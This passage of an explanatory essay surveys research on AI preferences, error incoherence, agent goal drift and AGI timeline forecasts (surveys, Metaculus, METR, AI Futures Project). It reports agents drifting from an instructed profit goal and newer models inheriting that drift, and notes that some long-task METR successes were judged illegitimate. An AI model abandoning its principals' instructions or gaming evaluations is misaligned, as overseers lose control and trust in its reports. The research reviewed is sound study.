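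Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models and found cycles that random noise around a single ranking could not explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. One explanation is that a model mixes several consistent rankings, as if each answer came from one member of a committee. Such a mixture often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did, though some models needed only one ranking on some tasks.

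### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

A model could have a perfectly consistent ranking of outcomes and never act on it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models and four kinds of writing task. They first worked out each model's preferences between outcomes. The resulting utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The researchers then told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its essay, translation or other writing won a competition.

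The models wrote no better when the prize was an outcome they ranked highly, which suggests that their preferences didn't work as goals. Judges who couldn't see the prize chose the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have written better, because telling them to try harder produced the better piece 76.8% of the time.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they did produce worse work when the prize was a plainly harmful cause, so the promised outcomes had some effect. This suggests that training had made them averse to helping with harm, but not that they used their whole ranking of outcomes to guide their actions.

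### Errors that grow less systematic

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied failures instead of preferences. An optimiser with the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time, while a confused system should fail in different ways. They separated the two with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same total error, but its average answer is right, so it has no bias and a variance of 16. Its error-incoherence is 1.

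Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate, so the extra time that hard questions take doesn't fully explain the pattern.

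Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a simple optimisation program. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

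Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their measure, incoherence, is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, incoherence rises from 20% to 50% even though variance has halved. Averaging several answers also reduces variance, but an agent can't do this with an action it has already taken, such as sending an email.

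The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives fitted them well. They warn that bias could dominate if developers train a very capable model on the wrong objective. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the case that most worries Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

The findings of Hägele and colleagues don't directly contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues measured the preferences models express in a single answer, and Hägele and colleagues measured how reliably models carry out a task. A chess player can want to win every game and still blunder in a different way each time. The studies conflict over what to expect from future systems, since Mazeika and colleagues' findings suggest that larger models will behave more like optimisers, while Hägele and colleagues'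 findings suggest that size alone won't ensure this.

### Whether agents keep to a goal

Tests of agents bear more directly on this question. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents had to keep to an assigned goal over long periods. All the agents drifted from it to some extent. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the stock-trading version of the simulation with newer models. They told each agent to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urged it to reduce emissions instead.

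Every newer model kept to the goal for all 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations, but GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model tested, did not. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, even though they were still instructed to maximise profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently avoided drifting across versions of the test.

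Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on a simpler task, in which it had to find its way through a grid to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the goal rather than to familiar layouts. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts. An optimiser whose sole objective was reaching the goal would have collected the key only if it lay on a shortest path.

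These agents got their goals from instructions, so the tests show that models can pursue an assigned goal, sometimes very steadily, but not that a model has a goal of its own that it carries from one task to the next. A godlike optimiser would need such a goal, but a badly chosen goal for a single task may be enough for an agent to do serious harm.

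## Choosing a definition for a forecast

A forecast gives the probability that some event will happen by some date, and people need to be able to tell later whether it happened. Anyone who predicted AGI for 2026 was right by some definitions and wrong by others. Four steps help to avoid this:

1. Name an event that people can observe.
2. Fix the threshold and the conditions, such as the cost, the success rate and the tools allowed.
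3. Say who decides whether the event has happened.
4. Check that the event matters for the decision at hand.

Suppose a city is deciding whether to sign a ten-year contract for a call centre with human staff. A forecast date for AGI would hardly help. A more useful forecast would give the chance that, by the end of 2029, a commercial AI system could resolve 90% of the city's calls without human help for less than half the present cost. To test the 90% figure, an outside auditor would judge 1,000 randomly chosen calls. If the forecast chance is 70%, the city should probably ask for a shorter contract.

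A lot of money can depend on who decides whether AGI has been achieved. According to *Why there is no AGI*, Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 agreement let OpenAI's board alone decide that the company had achieved AGI, and then withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology. In April 2026 the companies replaced this clause with a fixed date in 2032, so no one has to make that judgement.

Forecasters often neglect the last step, which is connecting the forecast to a decision. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, points out that officials who know an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. It recommends conditional forecasts, such as how the date would change with different levels of investment. It also matches the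 evidence to the decision. For example, security measures should respond to what AI systems can do, while policies for workers can respond to job losses and changes in productivity.

### Why the Legg–Hutter score cannot carry a date

Nobody could judge a forecast of when an AI system will first have a higher Legg–Hutter score than an average person, because nobody can calculate either score. The forecaster would also have to choose a universal machine, and a different choice might change which of the two scores higher. Even a reliable verdict would be of little use to the city, because a complex job such as answering its calls adds almost nothing directly to the score.

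The theory also gives no rate of progress. Forecasters usually extend a trend in something measurable, such as computing power, and then estimate its effect on what AI can do. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year. At that rate, the limit on program length in AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, could rise by about 3.3 bits a year. But the theory does not specify how much 3.3 bits would add to the score, and developers do not build AI this way.

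A forecaster could instead use the AIQ test, which estimates a similar score by sampling random programs. This would provide an observable number and a fixed machine, but the forecaster would still have to show that passing some threshold score matters.

### How wording moves the date

The choice of informal definition can shift a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes an autumn 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another 774 estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

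This is a paradox, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines could do every task better than people, they could also do a surgeon's job better, so the date for occupations should not be later, let alone 69 years later. For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption by employers.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made the obstacles to automation easier to imagine. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or have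 answered about adoption despite the instructions.

The format of the question also affected forecasts made under the same definition. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and others gave the chance of this happening within a set number of years. The 50% date was 17 years away, in about 2040, with the first format and 34 years away, in about 2057, with the second.

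Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the answers about tasks and occupations and used the median expert instead of the average probability. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski also found that people had reported the date for tasks far more widely than the later date for occupations. The experts still disagreed a lot in the combined data, with a quarter giving less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048 and another quarter giving more than 60%.

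Clear wording doesn't make a forecast accurate, either. The same survey put the solution of long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, but AI was solving problems of this kind within three years.

Newer surveys use other definitions. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, according to its *FAQ*. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used an unusually exact definition. The AI system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. More than half of the survey panel must agree that such a system exists.

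The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would misreport them. The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming it happens this century. The overall chance would therefore reach 50% in about 2057, though combining medians this way is only approximate. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

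Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. The respondents had chosen to take part in a survey about AI progress in 2025, so they may have expected faster progress than most researchers. They did well on short-term questions, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people with early and late dates for human-level AI were about equally accurate, so their success doesn't tell us which date to believe.

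### Metaculus's two questions

The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) uses tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. The stronger question, copied on another site as *When will the first general AI system be devised*, uses tasks that need only be possible for "at least some humans". Both require a single unified system, so a developer cannot use a separate program for each test. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* adds that the system must be able to explain its actions.

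| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A text-based Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | An average of 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and at least 75% in every subject |
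| Practical skill | Learning the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play | Assembling a complicated model car, and solving 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems |
| Median forecast, October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Median forecast, late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Range around the 2026 forecast | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 |

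AI systems have already reached some of these scores. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics, well above the 75th percentile. But under the rules, the training data must include fewer than ten SAT papers, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more. Several models have averaged over 90% on MMLU since 2024. Longterm Wiki describes systems such as GPT-4o and o3 as closest to meeting the language and reasoning conditions, and well behind in robotics and coding. AI has become much better at coding since then, so the model car is probably the hardest condition left.

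In a year of very rapid progress, the forecast for the weaker question moved by only six weeks, while the forecast for the stronger question moved by more than two and a half years. One possible reason is that someone has to stage the weaker test. No company earns much by teaching a single model an old Atari game under these restrictions, so the date may depend on interest in the test as well as on ability. In late October 2026, the range that Metaculus gave for the weaker question began at a date that had already passed.

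Over a longer period, the date in the stronger forecast moved about 25 years earlier. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the forecast's median was 2055 in January 2022. By November 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* gave 15 April 2030.

Both questions do well on the first two steps but are less useful for decisions. An AI system could transform office work without being able to assemble a model car. Another could pass every test and still be unable to do a job for months without supervision.

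### The ideal as a long-term guide

The best case for using the formal theory in forecasts is that present trends may be a poor guide to a very different future system. Genewein and colleagues write that forecasters can reduce uncertainty about superintelligence from below, by extending trends in today's AI, or from above, by using universal AI as a limit that no system can exceed. The limit does not depend on how today's systems work, so it would still hold if developers replaced language models with something else.

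The limit mainly constrains data efficiency, meaning how much an agent can learn from a given amount of evidence. No predictor makes fewer errors than Solomonoff's method when averaged over all computable environments with the universal prior. Evidence matters however intelligent the agent is. If a safe has a random 20-bit code and gives no clues, even a perfect reasoner needs about half a million attempts on average, because there are about a million possible codes. A forecaster should reject any scenario in which a machine learns something that its evidence does not contain.

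However, the limit holds only on average, so a specialised system can still learn faster in a particular environment. It also leaves out dates, costs and most individual capabilities. Similarly, knowing that no spacecraft can exceed the speed of light would not have helped anyone in 1950 to forecast the year of the first Moon landing.

Genewein and colleagues take their numbers from trends. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. They discuss four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new methods, large groups of agents, and AI that improves AI. Only the first has a historical record that forecasters can fit a model to.

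Small errors in a growth rate also compound into large ones. If effective computing power grows by between 5 and 20 times a year, it will grow by between 125 and 8,000 times in three years. Genewein and colleagues therefore warn that a median forecast may not help decision makers much, and recommend using several models and revising them often. They call their use of the Legg–Hutter score "not literal" and don't use it to predict dates.

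Shane Legg doesn't use his formal measure in his forecast either. He has given roughly even odds of AGI by 2028 since about 2011, and repeated this in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He relies on the informal definition he had in mind when he suggested the term.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would drop AGI from forecasts altogether. Their 2025 AI Snake Oil essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, compares it with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and its use immediately affected the war and world politics. They argue that AGI has neither property. No particular level of ability has special importance, and the economic effects will take decades because businesses have to develop products, train workers and reorganise.

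They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a serious flaw in each:

- Definitions based on impact, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, describe the world as well as the AI system. Whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients.
- Definitions based on inner workings, such as real understanding, are hard to test, because a system can behave in a humanlike way without working like a human mind.
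- Definitions based on benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that do well on the benchmark but may not be useful elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act. The old contract between Microsoft and OpenAI is a counterexample, since Microsoft could have lost valuable rights after an announcement. But this was only because of a clause in the contract, which the companies have since removed. The argument about slow adoption is less decisive, because AI might speed up AI research inside a few companies long before most businesses have adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is possible and that people need early warning of it. They add that definitions of AGI don't provide the warning, because a system could be an AGI but far from improving itself, or close to improving itself but not an AGI.

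The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving counters that a vague destination can still give a clear direction from far away. A driver leaving Edinburgh for London, about 400 miles south, doesn't need to know whether London begins at its ring road or at its central station. The difference is less than 5% of the journey, though it is all of the distance left once the driver reaches the ring road.

This is a good defence of AGI as a long-term goal, and of preparing for it when it seemed decades away. In January 2022, when the stronger Metaculus forecast was 33 years away, a dispute over two or three years hardly mattered. By November 2026, the weaker question's date was about 10 months away and the stronger one's about 41 months, so choosing the stronger question made the wait about four times as long. The general direction is still clear, but someone planning for the next few years now needs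 a more exact definition of AGI.

### Forecasting particular capabilities

A forecast can instead predict a specific ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes with a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks time horizons for public models.

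Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) puts the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a 40-hour working week in about seven months.

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% delays the forecast date for any given task length by about 13 months. The best 80% time horizon in April 2026 was 1.5 hours, an eighth of the 12-hour horizon at 50%, and closing that gap takes three doublings, or about 13 months at this pace.

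Forecasts of such figures can also be wrong quickly and visibly. In the 2026 survey, the median expert and superforecaster expected an 80% time horizon of about three and a half hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that the median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. At the growth rate METR has measured, the horizon would rise from Mythos's figure to eight hours in about six months.

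However, the measure is running short of difficult tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, only 31 of which take people eight hours or longer. Reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Metavert reports that METR has published no time horizon for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A forecaster who relies on this measure should say in advance what will happen to the forecast if METR can no longer measure the best models.

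The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses milestones more closely tied to whether AI will speed up its own development. One is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. New models had improved faster than expected, but he had also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. He estimated that the time horizon doubles every four months, so the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

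By August the group had doubts about the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to measure how much speed AI adds to engineers at AI companies, and to project this extra speed forward from its trend. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast, the extra speed would be 0.5. Three doublings would raise it to 4, making engineers five times as fast.

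A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which arrives roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. After this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

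These milestones matter more for decisions than the Metaculus tests do, but they are harder to observe. Outsiders cannot see which of two imaginary workforces a company would prefer, and a company might keep its researchers for legal or political reasons after AI had overtaken them. The evidence behind the new forecast is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. But the group publishes predictions that people can check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, and later revised this to about 75%.

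A government planning for changes in employment needs a different measure. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers judge AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US Department of Labor list. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030. Success here means only "minimally sufficient quality", which might be enough for an internal memo but not for a legal contract.

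Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on events that would make officials reconsider their plans. Their examples are AI completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Outsiders could check for the first with a test like METR's. Checking for the second would require companies to agree on how to measure the share of research that is automated and to disclose it, and Sarma and colleagues warn that competition may make companies reluctant to do either.
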